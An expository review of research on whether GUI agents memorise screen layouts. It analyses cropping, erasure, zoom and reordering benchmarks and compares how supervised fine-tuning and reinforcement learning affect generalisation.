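Cropping changes a button's coordinates without removing it. For example, a button at (300, 500) on a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels is in the top left quadrant. When that quadrant is enlarged to fill the screen, the button moves to (600, 1000). An agent that reads the screen should click there, while one that relies on an absolute position should still click (300, 500).

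After cropping, the button is generally twice as far from the nearest corner of the screen, so it has moved by its original distance from that corner. Only a button that started within 50 pixels of a corner would stay within the 50-pixel limit for consistency. An agent that still finds the button should therefore have a consistency near zero.

This interpretation depends on how Cheng and colleagues computed consistency for cropped screens. Their formula covers only masking and editing, and they do not state whether they converted the new clicks back to positions on the original screen. Their results make sense only if they compared the raw coordinates on each image instead. GUI-Owl-7B clicked correctly in 61.1% of cropped steps, and converting those clicks back would put most of them near the original ones, yet its consistency is 0.36%. OS-Genesis-8B has 95.6% consistency but almost no correct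 steps.

A high value after cropping thus means that the agent repeated its old coordinates on a very different picture. If the value is low, the agent clicked somewhere else, and that click could be right or wrong.

In this test, only two of the eleven agents, both from OS-Genesis, seemed to use mostly absolute positions. They repeated their old coordinates in 86.0% and 95.6% of cropped steps and got nearly all of those steps wrong. OdysseyAgent-7B had the next highest rate of repetition, at 5.7%.

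Aguvis-7B clicked the vacated spot just as reliably, but after cropping it almost never repeated its old coordinates, and it found the button in 53.0% of steps. Its clicks on missing buttons must therefore have depended on the rest of the screen. It may have memorized the arrangement of elements or inferred the button's position from its neighbors. The same goes for most clicks on vacated spots by GUI-R1, the UI-TARS models, GUI-Owl and AgentCPM-GUI.

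Aguvis-7B still lost 47.0% of its steps when the screen was cropped, even though the button was visible and twice as large. An agent that depends on a familiar layout would lose steps this way, since cropping removes most of the layout. But a crop also looks unlike any normal phone screen, and it can remove headings or neighboring items that the instruction refers to.

### Is OS-Genesis really remembering?

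The OS-Genesis result is almost too strong to be plausible. If 95.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct clicks would have been the same on a very different image, the model hardly uses the image to choose where to click. Yet it places more than half of its AndroidControl clicks correctly when it has the step instruction, so it would have to get the right position from memory alone for about half of the clicks in a large and varied set of phone tasks.

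Alternatively, the agent may have taken its coordinates from an input that cropping left unchanged. For example, an accessibility tree in the prompt would still list every element at its old position, so an agent reading the tree would repeat its old clicks under all three alterations. Cheng and colleagues used each agent's official prompt but do not report whether any prompt included a tree. A software error that passed the original screenshot to the model would produce much the same clicks. Giving the agent a blank image would help check for both.

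If the result holds up, it suggests that the behavior comes from fine-tuning. OS-Genesis-7B, Aguvis-7B and UI-TARS-7B-SFT all started from the same pretrained model, Qwen2-VL-7B, but only OS-Genesis-7B kept repeating its coordinates after cropping. Unlike OS-Genesis-7B, the other two had further pretraining on interface data before SFT. OdysseyAgent-7B, which had the next highest consistency, also skipped this step. However, these are only a few agents, and they also differ in their data and prompts.

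A better test would be to erase the button and then crop the screen. In the phone example, this would move the gap from (300, 500) to (600, 1000). An agent using absolute position would still click the old point, while one using the surroundings would click the new one. Researchers could repeat this on an invented interface that no model has seen in training, to tell whether the agent is remembering the arrangement or making a sensible guess.

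### Changing the text instead of the picture

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agents depend on the instruction. For steps that involve typing or opening an app, they replaced the step instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". GUI-Owl-7B then failed 97.7% of the steps and OS-Genesis-7B 85.4%, while Aguvis-7B failed only 6.6%. Cheng and colleagues interpret a low failure rate here as reliance on visual memory, but an agent that knows the overall goal might also be right to ignore an unrelated instruction. OS-Genesis-7B's high failure rate adds to the impression that it acts mainly on text, since it responds to a changed instruction but hardly at all to a changed picture.

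Another test removed either the screen or the instruction for steps such as waiting and pressing back. Without a usable screen, UI-TARS-7B-SFT correctly chose to wait in 99.2% of the waiting steps, which Cheng and colleagues call an action shortcut. This is weak evidence that the agent memorized a sequence, because the instruction for a waiting step presumably tells it to wait.

### Model size and reinforcement learning

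Cheng and colleagues conclude that making a model larger mainly increases its capacity for spatial memory and does not consistently improve its reasoning. The erasure test can't support a claim that strong, because a larger model that is better at inferring where a missing button belongs would also click the vacated spot more often, and the test would count those clicks as memory.

They find that RL helps somewhat, especially in agents that write out their reasoning before acting. AgentCPM-GUI-8B and GUI-Owl-7B have the highest reflection scores on masked screens, at 18.2% and 13.7%. But they think such agents give up too easily when the layout is unfamiliar. On cropped screens, where the button was still visible, AgentCPM-GUI-8B backed out, waited or declared the task finished in 13.7% of steps.

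However, both traits also appear without RL. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B was trained without RL and lost 44.8% of its masked steps, more than GUI-Owl-7B did, and its reflection score on cropped screens was 12.3%. In the closest comparison, within the UI-TARS family, the SFT version lost 34.0% of its masked steps, and the version with added preference training, which Cheng and colleagues count as RL, lost 35.6%.

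### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the erasure and cropping tests on the stronger models of 2026. The agents in this study are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current commercial agents click where a button used to be. Newer models are probably better at noticing that a button is missing, but they may also be better at guessing where it was, and these two changes would have opposite effects on their scores.

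Developers still guard against the problem. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that turns video tutorials into training data for GUI agents, so it has to find the coordinates of each click. Its first prompt encourages the model to give a best guess whenever there is a plausible match. Uncertain cases go to a more cautious pass, where the model is explicitly allowed to answer that the target is absent, so that it does not infer coordinates from the usual layout. Without that option, guesses based on where a target usually appears could be recorded as correct answers in the next agent's training data.

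## Do agents miss when the same page is rescaled, restyled or reordered?

Zooming a web page out to 70% makes GUI agents miss more often, while restyling the page and shuffling its buttons has little effect on average. Both results come from *GUI-Perturbed*, in which Wang, Sikka and colleagues changed how the page looked but kept every target on it, so an agent that reads the screen can still find and click them. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, had removed the button, so a click on its old spot might have been a sensible guess.

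### One step, four versions of the page

The 390 steps come from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks. Each page appears in four versions: unchanged, at 70% zoom, restyled with its buttons in random order, and with smaller text. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the steps by hand and kept a step only if the target's box was correct and the instruction was unambiguous in all four versions.

Every step comes with a direct instruction that names the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational instruction that locates it by its direction from a neighboring element, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'".

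Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the same model after further training on GUI data, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after reinforcement learning for clicking. Each of the three models answered both kinds of instruction, once with written reasoning and once without, which makes four configurations per model and twelve in all. Each altered version therefore yields 12 × 390 = 4,680 comparisons with the original page.

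### Counting lost and gained clicks

If altering a page turns 50 hits into misses and 50 misses into hits, the hit rate stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which one click hit and the other missed. Each pair has one click on the original page and one on the altered page.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean one way, and it ignores every pair that did not flip. If the change to the page made no difference, a flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. For b losses and c gains, the statistic is

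χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Across its four configurations, GTA1 lost 169 hits under zoom and gained 79, an average of about 42 lost and 20 gained per configuration. This means that 62 of 390 results flipped (16%) and the hit rate fell by 22/390, or 5.6 points. The statistic is (22 − 1)²/62 ≈ 7.1, well above the threshold. On the restyled pages, GTA1 lost 126 hits and gained 118, or about 32 and 30 per configuration. The number of flips is the same, but the statistic is only (2 − 1)²/62 ≈ 0.02.

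The totals for all three models are:

| Change to the page | Hits lost | Hits gained | Flip rate | Average drop in hit rate | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| New style, buttons reordered | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 significant results by chance on average, so the one significant result, for restyling, is weak evidence by itself.

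Wang and colleagues interpret the high flip rates as a sign of instability, even where the average hardly moved. They report no second run on the unchanged pages, so this interpretation is hard to judge. If the models choose their answers partly at random, some flips would occur even on identical screenshots. But random variation would not favor losses over gains, so it can't explain the two-to-one imbalance under zoom.

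### What the shuffled buttons show

Of the three changes, reordering tests layout memorization most directly. In the editor example, an agent that relies on position or arrangement clicks Export after Save and Export trade places. If these models had found many of their targets that way, shuffling should have turned many hits into misses and few misses into hits. The net loss was only 1.2 points, which is evidence against a strong dependence on button order, at least for these models and pages.

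Restyling affected the two kinds of instruction differently, which the total doesn't show. The published percentages imply that the models lost 141 hits and gained 90 on direct instructions, and lost 237 and gained 230 on relational ones. All three models did slightly worse on direct instructions after restyling, by 2.2 points on average, and one of these three drops is the only significant result.

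The direct instructions also isolate the effect of the page change better than the relational ones, which identify a target by its neighbor. The program picks that neighbor after altering the page, so shuffling can change the instruction as well as the screen. The new instruction alone could turn some correct answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into correct ones.

A small average loss could still hide a larger effect. Wang and colleagues do not separate targets that moved from those that didn't. If only one target in five moved, an overall loss of 2.2 points could mean a loss of 11 points among those that moved. The new styles may also have made some buttons easier to see, which would offset losses from the shuffling. The experiment also tests only general GUI models, and an agent fine-tuned on recordings of one website would have more to memorize.

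Position has a clearer effect when an agent is free to choose any item. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let four agents browse listings of laptops, headphones, hotels and news stories and click an item. UI-TARS-7B chose an item in 25.6% of trials when it came first and in 11.1% when the same item came last. Larger cards and high-contrast backgrounds also attracted clicks, while font style and text color made little difference.

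Wang and colleagues cite this as consistent with their view that models memorize positions. But no item in those listings was the correct one, and people also reasonably start from the top of a list. An agent that does so might still find a named button wherever it is.

### Did zoom disturb a memory or shrink the target?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that the models encode absolute positions at a fixed scale. They describe models clicking whatever is now where the target used to be, as a model that had memorized the position would. But Wang and colleagues don't count these clicks or list them separately among their eight failure types.

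Wang and colleagues open their blog post on the experiment with a different kind of error. UI-TARS-1.5-7B was told to click the "View Deal" button for a particular flight, but at 70% zoom it clicked a fake "View Deal" button in an advertisement. It may have confused two buttons with the same label, an error that requires no memory of where the right one had been.

The hit rates limit how much absolute position can matter. Suppose the page shrinks to 70% of its size toward its top left corner. A button 100 pixels wide whose center was 800 pixels from the left edge now spans pixels 525 to 595, so a model repeating its old coordinates would miss by more than 200 pixels. The three models still hit between 83.6% and 89.2% of the targets in direct instructions. Zoom turned 193 of 2,340 direct attempts, about 8%, from hits into misses. Memorized coordinates can hardly explain more than that 8%,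 apart from a few targets so close to the corner that they barely move.

A simpler explanation for the misses is that the targets are smaller. At 70% zoom, a target keeps 49% of its area (0.7 × 0.7), and its text shrinks as well. If the window stays the same size, the screenshot also shows about twice as much of the page, so there are more elements the agent could confuse with the target.

Ordinary imprecision could then produce the whole drop. This estimate assumes that clicks are normally distributed vertically around a button's center, with the same spread in pixels at any zoom. If 92.8% of them land on the button, which was GTA1's hit rate on direct instructions, the button's edge is 1.8 standard deviations from its center. Shrinking the button brings the edge to 1.26 standard deviations and lowers the predicted hit rate to 79%. GTA1's actual rate was 89.2%. Real misses have other causes,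 and a model may aim more precisely at smaller targets, but the calculation shows that a drop of this size can occur without memorization.

*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that target size affects accuracy. It enlarged targets by cropping screenshots around them. With a suitable crop, models hit 24.1% of the targets they had missed on the full screen and missed only 1.3% of those they had hit. Most of the newly hit targets needed little enlargement, and the median target filled just 0.32% of the cropped screenshot at the first success. The crops put most targets near the center, so a habit of clicking the middle would also have helped, but accuracy fell again at the tightest crops, where such a habit should help most.

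In a separate test, Liu and colleagues kept the target the same size but placed unrelated screenshots beside the page. Accuracy fell for most models, so extra clutter may also contribute to the zoom effect.

Other work also suggests that size contributes to errors. In *MedSPOT*'s clinical software, small controls were the hardest to locate under each of three definitions of "small". *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces errors on ScreenSpot-Pro mainly to high image resolution and to intricate, easily confused interface elements.

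None of the twelve comparisons for smaller text was significant, but this is at most weak evidence against this explanation, because the change was much milder than zoom. The smaller-text setting cut font sizes by 20% and never below 11 pixels, so a 12-pixel label shrank to 11 pixels, compared with 8.4 at 70% zoom. It also left much of the layout, including many icons and boxes, at or near its original size.

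*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same combination of changes as zoom. When Windows screenshots were placed in a smaller window over a desktop background, all twelve models missed more often, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's miss rate rose from 20.6% to 38.9%. When the screenshots were instead cropped to the target and its surroundings, eight of the twelve still did worse than on the full screenshot. Enlargement evidently doesn't help much when the crop removes context that the instruction refers to.

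Text size and memorization could also combine to cause errors. If models rely on memorized positions mainly when a target is hard to recognize, the smaller text on a zoomed-out page might trigger errors from memorization that doesn't normally affect their clicks.

Adding a blank strip, say 300 pixels wide, along the left edge of the page and widening the screenshot by the same amount would easily separate the two explanations. Every element would move without shrinking or shifting relative to its neighbors. A model that relies on absolute position would miss, whereas one that struggles with small targets should do about as well as before. Counting how many misses land in the target's old box would add to the evidence, provided that number is compared with the number landing in other boxes equally far from the target.

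### Instructions that name a neighbor

The largest drops in *GUI-Perturbed* came from changing the instructions rather than the page. On the original screenshots, switching from direct to relational instructions lowered the hit rate by 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 for UI-TARS-1.5. Wang and colleagues consider this the models' main weakness and attribute it to poor spatial reasoning.

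Failure on relational instructions matters in practice, but it isn't by itself evidence of layout memorization, because nothing has moved. A relational instruction doesn't name the target, so a model that always reads labels could fail too. It has to find the neighboring element, work out the direction, and then locate a second element that the instruction describes only by its type.

*GUI-Primitives* tries to separate these steps by pairing instructions that share a screenshot and a reference element but differ in the relation, so that "left of" and "right of" lead to different targets. None of the nineteen models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, hit more than about 32% of the targets. Depending on the relation, between 60% and 92% of clicks landed on neither of the pair's two targets. When a click did land on one of them, that target was correct about 90% of the time for horizontal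 position, vertical position and nearness. For containment and overlap, it was correct only slightly more than half the time, which is not measurably better than chance.

This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in locating elements. When the researchers marked the two candidates on the screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 22% to 57% and GPT-5's from 30% to 87%. But the marks also narrow the choice to two, so part of the gain comes from an easier task. Clicks on the reference element also count as landing on neither candidate, and those could well reflect a misunderstood instruction rather than a failure to locate the element.

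The easier directions also differ between the two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' models did better with "right" than with "left" or "above". In *GUI-Primitives*, clicks landed on one of the two candidates 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. Of the clicks that landed on a candidate, 97% were correct for "left of" and 72% for "right of". A general preference for one side of the screen can't explain both results. Where each benchmark places its targets may matter more.

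### Comparing the three training stages

The three models come from successive stages of training the same model, so Wang and colleagues can compare those stages. The table shows hit rates averaged over answers with and without reasoning.

| Model | What the stage added | Direct | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General base model | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
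| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI data, SFT and preference training | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | RL with a reward for correct clicks | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Preference training teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. After SFT and preference training, the hit rate on relational instructions was ten points lower than the base model's, even though direct instructions had improved. It then rose 31 points after RL. The earlier drop does not show up on ScreenSpot-v2, where the base model scores 88.8% and UI-TARS-1.5 scores 89.7%.

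On relational instructions, GTA1's hit rate drops the most under zoom, by 7.9 points, compared with 5.4 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 4.9 for Qwen2.5-VL. But GTA1 had more hits on the original page, and it lost a smaller share of them, about 22% against 24% for Qwen2.5-VL and 34% for UI-TARS-1.5. On direct instructions, the shares are 7%, 9% and 11%, in the same order. By this measure, GTA1 is slightly steadier than the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, and clearly steadier than UI-TARS-1.5.

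Wang and colleagues suggest that SFT on GUI data helps models match names to elements but can weaken spatial reasoning, and that RL with a click reward teaches spatial reasoning better. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because UI-TARS trained on about 50 billion tokens of GUI material and GTA1's RL stage used five other collections. The training recipe for UI-TARS-1.5 is not public, so the description of its stages comes from the earlier UI-TARS.

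The prompts also differ. UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions was 63.3 points without written reasoning and 48.7 with it, so part of its deficit depends on whether it writes out its reasoning. GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition. It had been trained to output only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues adapted its reasoning prompt from UI-TARS-1.5's.

Liu and colleagues' results are further evidence of the difference between GTA1 and the base model. When they rewrote instructions to describe the target's position relative to its neighbors, GTA1's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 50.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose only from 32.8% to 34.8%.

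The evidence on UI-TARS-1.5 conflicts, however. Jandial and colleagues wrote 1,712 instructions for 100 desktop elements, describing each element in about 17 different ways. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 20.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 41.2%, but UI-TARS did worse than Qwen on Wang and colleagues' relational instructions.

The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. Many of Jandial and colleagues' instructions describe the target's appearance as well as its position, and they found that models miss more often when an instruction gives only the position. Training on GUI data could have made UI-TARS-1.5 better at matching words to elements, which would help when the instruction describes the target but could hurt when it names only a neighboring element. For example, when asked for the button above "Email", the model might click "Email" itself. Counting how many of the relational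 misses land on the named neighbor would test this.

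## Is supervised fine-tuning at fault, and does reinforcement learning avoid it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tends to help less than reinforcement learning (RL) on unfamiliar interfaces, but much of that gap seems to come from the training data and the length of training. RL doesn't reliably prevent layout memorization. RL agents also lose most of their skill at multi-step navigation when icons move, and some of their gains don't extend beyond the tasks in the training set.

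### The general claim

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model on two tasks that don't involve GUIs. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow walking directions past landmarks in a city. They trained the model with SFT or RL from the same starting checkpoint, then changed one feature of each task. The table gives accuracy in percent for the versions with images:

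| Change at test time | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cities around the world instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT lowered performance in every row, while RL raised it. The 2.5% score is so low that the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

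However, after each attempt during RL, a checking program reported the result and the model could try again. Training for single clicks usually lacks this advantage. In the text version of the card game, RL with up to ten attempts gained 6.0 points under the new rule, while RL with one attempt gained only 0.5.

RL's success also depended on how much SFT came first. Without any SFT, the base model's answers were too rambling to score, and RL failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore accuracy under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one.

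Later work traces much of the problem to SFT's training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, 2025) used the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. SFT models kept following the old rules when every training example had the same instruction template, but they could follow new instructions when the templates varied. Varying the templates applies domain randomization to instructions instead of screens. With both varied templates and written reasoning in the training answers, SFT matched or beat RL.

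The amount of data matters too. RL generates many attempts at each problem, so it can learn from many different correct answers, while SFT often gets only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SFT as many correct attempts as RL had, and it generalized much better. With the same total number of attempts, SFT matched RL, and with a better mix of sources it outperformed RL. That study used language models. For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers a data-based explanation and proposes filtering SFT examples to close the gap.

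### Why the two methods might differ for clicks

SFT keeps raising the probability of the recorded point, even after the model reliably hits the button. In the common form of RL for clicking, the i-th click in a group of attempts gets the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Suppose the model tries eight clicks and six land on Save. With a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each hit gets a weight of +0.58 and each miss −1.73. If all eight land on Save, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change.

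RL may therefore preserve more of the pretrained model's abilities, but for the same reason it can't correct a memorized position while the Save button is still in that position.

### A small comparison on phone screens

Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, made an early version of this argument for GUI agents. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with SFT on 500 phone tasks, and separately with RL on only 136 phone tasks, 101 of them clicks. Both sets drew on the phone part of ScreenSpot, so the useful scores are those for websites, desktop programs and ScreenSpot-Pro:

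| Hit rate (%) | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web icons | 43.2 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| Web text | 60.0 | 78.3 | 85.2 |
| Desktop icons | 40.0 | 46.4 | 59.3 |
| Desktop text | 80.9 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 11.8 | 10.8 | 17.8 |

They conclude from ScreenSpot-Pro that SFT becomes much less effective outside its training domain, but the drop there is only about 16 of 1,581 tasks, which could easily be chance. RL did better throughout, but SFT on phone screens improved all four web and desktop scores, so the model clearly learned something that transfers.

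The training sets also differed in how tasks were selected. For RL, Lu, Chai and colleagues kept only tasks that the base model had failed, and found that this worked better than using random tasks or the full dataset. SFT used the whole phone set, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with that of task selection. Their later RL model, trained on about 2,000 examples and without written reasoning, reached 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, an improvement more than twice as large as the gap between SFT and RL in the table.

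### SFT on a simulated Windows desktop

*WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how SFT changes a model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar screens. The researchers built 54,425 grounding examples from an imitation of Windows 11 that runs in a browser, and used them to train Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters.

Over 1,000 training steps, accuracy on new screenshots from the same simulator rose from 70.0% to 82.1%. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 52.2% to 45.8% by step 500, then rose to 47.1%. The net loss of 5.1 points, or about 78 of 1,530 tasks, is too large to explain by the choice of test tasks.

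Li Chen and colleagues call this "a clean memorization signature". But accuracy rose slightly on the two other unfamiliar benchmarks, ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G, which tests grounding on operating-system screens. The average over all three fell only from 60.9% to 60.8%.

They also tried a form of distillation in which a student model learned to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. The teacher was either a running average of the student's weights or a larger model from the same family, with about 4 billion parameters. The teacher received the screenshot and a rough hint about the target's location, while the student got no hint. Training skipped batches in which none of the teacher's clicks hit the target.

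The table shows the main results. Li Chen and colleagues chose each trained model's checkpoint by its average score on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. This slightly inflates the trained models' scores and explains why SFT has 47.6% here instead of 47.1%.

| Training | Simulator | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.0 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 83.0 |
| SFT | 82.1 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 85.9 |
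| SFT, then RL from step 900 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 87.6 |
| SFT, then RL from step 100 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 87.7 |
| Distillation from its own average | 76.8 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 88.8 |
| Distillation from the larger model | 76.5 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 89.5 |
| Larger-model distillation, then RL from step 100 | 76.5 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 88.8 |

The distillation rows are the best evidence here that supervised training isn't itself the problem. Distillation is also imitation, and it used the same screens, yet it raised accuracy on all three unfamiliar benchmarks. The difference can't be explained by distillation's fewer updates (it skipped 19% to 38% of the batches), because SFT's score on ScreenSpot-Pro had already fallen after half the steps.

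The training target may explain it better. SFT trains the student to output the exact center of the button, while a teacher's targets give some probability to nearby answers and are closer to what the student would have written.

RL recovered part of what SFT had lost, and it worked better after 100 steps of SFT than after 900. Li Chen and colleagues suggest that long SFT makes the model's attempts nearly identical, so the attempts all get the same reward and the weights in the formula above are close to zero. The training logs for the larger-model distillation fit this explanation, since the run that started late had more groups of attempts with identical rewards.

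Skipping the supervised stage didn't work. Applying RL directly to the base model never brought its accuracy on simulator screens above 30%, mainly because its answers were badly formatted. This is surprising, since the model scores 70% on those screens without training, but RL sampled its answers at a high temperature, which makes malformed output more likely.

### Other reasons to fail on unfamiliar screens

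Layout memorization is only one possible reason for the drop on ScreenSpot-Pro. The benchmark has high resolution, small targets, and different icons and vocabulary from the simulated desktop, and SFT could have weakened the model's ability to handle any of these. The simulator also varied the window size, wallpaper and window arrangement, so the training already discouraged some kinds of position memorization.

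A score below the base model's also means that the model lost a skill it had before. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure this forgetting instead of how well a new skill carries over. An agent can forget how to read small icons, for example, without having memorized any layout.

The same ambiguity affects tests on new apps. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 phone agents the same goals in different apps, 52 in all, and found that success in the original app did not transfer reliably. A new app has a different layout, but it also has different icons and labels and may require different steps. Tran and colleagues therefore also ran the agents with sub-goals that apply to any app and classified the reason for each failed run.

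### Changing one feature at a time

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulator that can separate these causes. Its pages form a tree, and clicking an icon opens another page. The agent must get from one numbered page to another, such as page 0 to page 6. The icons are uncommon pictures with random names, so general knowledge of software is little help.

The tree has five main branches. SFT used full routes from two of them, RL used routes from two others, and the fifth served as the test. SFT also covered the single-click links in every branch, so an agent could know what each icon in the test branch opened, but it had to work out the longer routes from those links.

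The experiment compared three agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had only SFT. The other two added RL:

- Single-turn RL trained the model on one step of a prepared route at a time. It rewarded the right type of action, a click inside the right icon, a correct name for the clicked icon, and the right format.
- Multi-turn RL let the model click its way through the simulator and rewarded it only for reaching the target page.

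The researchers then made four altered versions of the simulator. They replaced the icons' pictures, changed their names, moved them to random positions, or added irrelevant icons, and kept the other features the same. The table shows accuracy in percent on single-click tasks and on longer routes:

| Version | One click: SFT | One click: single-turn RL | One click: multi-turn RL | Routes: SFT | Routes: single-turn RL | Routes: multi-turn RL |
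|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64.6 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 41.8 | 52.3 | 52.4 |
| New pictures | 63.9 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| New names | 61.2 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Moved icons | 64.6 | 68.8 | 70.5 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Extra icons | 57.5 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 21.9 | 23.6 | 27.1 |

Moving the icons had no effect on performance in single-click tasks, even for the agent trained only with SFT, so none of the agents can have relied much on absolute positions for these tasks.

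On longer routes, however, moving the icons lowered accuracy by 30 to 35 points, even though each icon kept its picture, its name and the page it opened. An agent that chose icons by picture or name should have found the same route as before, so the drop suggests that the agents' knowledge of routes depended partly on where the icons were. New pictures and new names lowered accuracy even more, although every icon stayed in place. The agents may therefore have tied routes to the look of the whole screen, including the icons' positions.

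Whether RL made the agents more robust to moved icons depends on the measure. The RL agents kept a larger share of their accuracy on routes (33% and 40%, compared with 29% for SFT), but they lost more percentage points because they started higher. With new pictures or names, RL's lead of more than ten percentage points on routes disappeared.

Even the RL agents' lead on the unaltered version is hard to credit to RL alone. They had trained on routes from two branches where SFT covered no routes. The comparison includes no agent that continued SFT on those routes, which might have helped too.

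On familiar branches, SFT scored 98.9% overall, single-turn RL 97.6% and multi-turn RL only 67.3%. *GUI Exploration Lab* interprets multi-turn RL's low score as a sign that it avoids overfitting. Forgetting is at least as plausible an explanation, because multi-turn RL scored about the same as single-turn RL on the unaltered test branch (63.3% against 63.1%). Multi-turn RL did have a small advantage when the agents had to complete tasks by acting in the simulator. It succeeded on the first try in 17.5% of tasks, compared with 17.2% for single-turn RL and 14.3% for SFT.

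As in *WinDOM*, RL worked better after less SFT, and single-turn RL reached its highest reward after one SFT pass through the data rather than five. The differences between the agents shrank on real software. After further training on 24,000 real examples, the SFT and single-turn RL agents both averaged 70.9% over eight benchmarks, and the multi-turn RL agent averaged 72.0%.

### When RL's gains don't transfer

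RL, too, can improve an agent on only the tasks it trained on. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop programs, and tested it on 96 others. They compared ordinary RL with a version that stores successful attempts and reuses one when all new attempts at a task fail.

| Success rate (%) | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with stored successes |
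|---|---|---|---|
| 32 trained tasks | 43.8 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| 96 unseen tasks | 55.2 | 52.1 | 56.3 |

After ordinary RL, the agent solved eight more of the trained tasks but three fewer of the unseen ones. When RL also reused stored successes, the agent solved one more unseen task than before training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that reusing successes reduces overfitting, but changes of one to three tasks out of 96 are too small to show an effect in either direction.

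This is evidence that RL does not automatically generalize, but not that the agent memorized layouts. The unseen tasks came from the same benchmark and probably involved many of the same programs, so a remembered layout would often still have been correct. RL may instead have taught the agent steps specific to the 32 tasks.

Other RL agents have transferred better, but their gains are hard to attribute to better clicking. *MobileForge* (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter agent on tasks in one phone benchmark, AndroidWorld, and tested it on another, MobileWorld. Its success rate on MobileWorld rose from 37.6% to 41.0%, or four more tasks out of 117. A weaker starting model transferred less well, so the outcome depended strongly on the agent's ability before RL.

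*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports a much larger effect. After RL on live iPhone apps, its agents did nearly seven times as well as the SFT baseline on Android. But RL trained only the part that plans the next action. The part that finds the element on the screen was trained only with SFT. The improvement therefore shows that RL can help planning transfer to another operating system, but not that it makes an agent less dependent on remembered positions.

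### Letting the model see where it clicked

Zhao and colleagues used RL and also changed how the model produces a position. Their model, GUI-Cursor, starts with a visible cursor in the middle of the screenshot. It describes where the target is relative to the cursor and gives a new position. The software redraws the cursor there, and the model either moves it again or stops. In the Save example, if the model first moved to the memorized (1220, 40), the redrawn cursor would appear on an empty part of the toolbar, and the model could correct the mistake before clicking.

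Zhao and colleagues reward a final position in or near the target. They subtract points if the model stops in the wrong place, leaves the target after reaching it, ends up farther away than its first guess, or returns to an earlier position. Without the penalty for stopping in the wrong place, the model almost never made a second correction.

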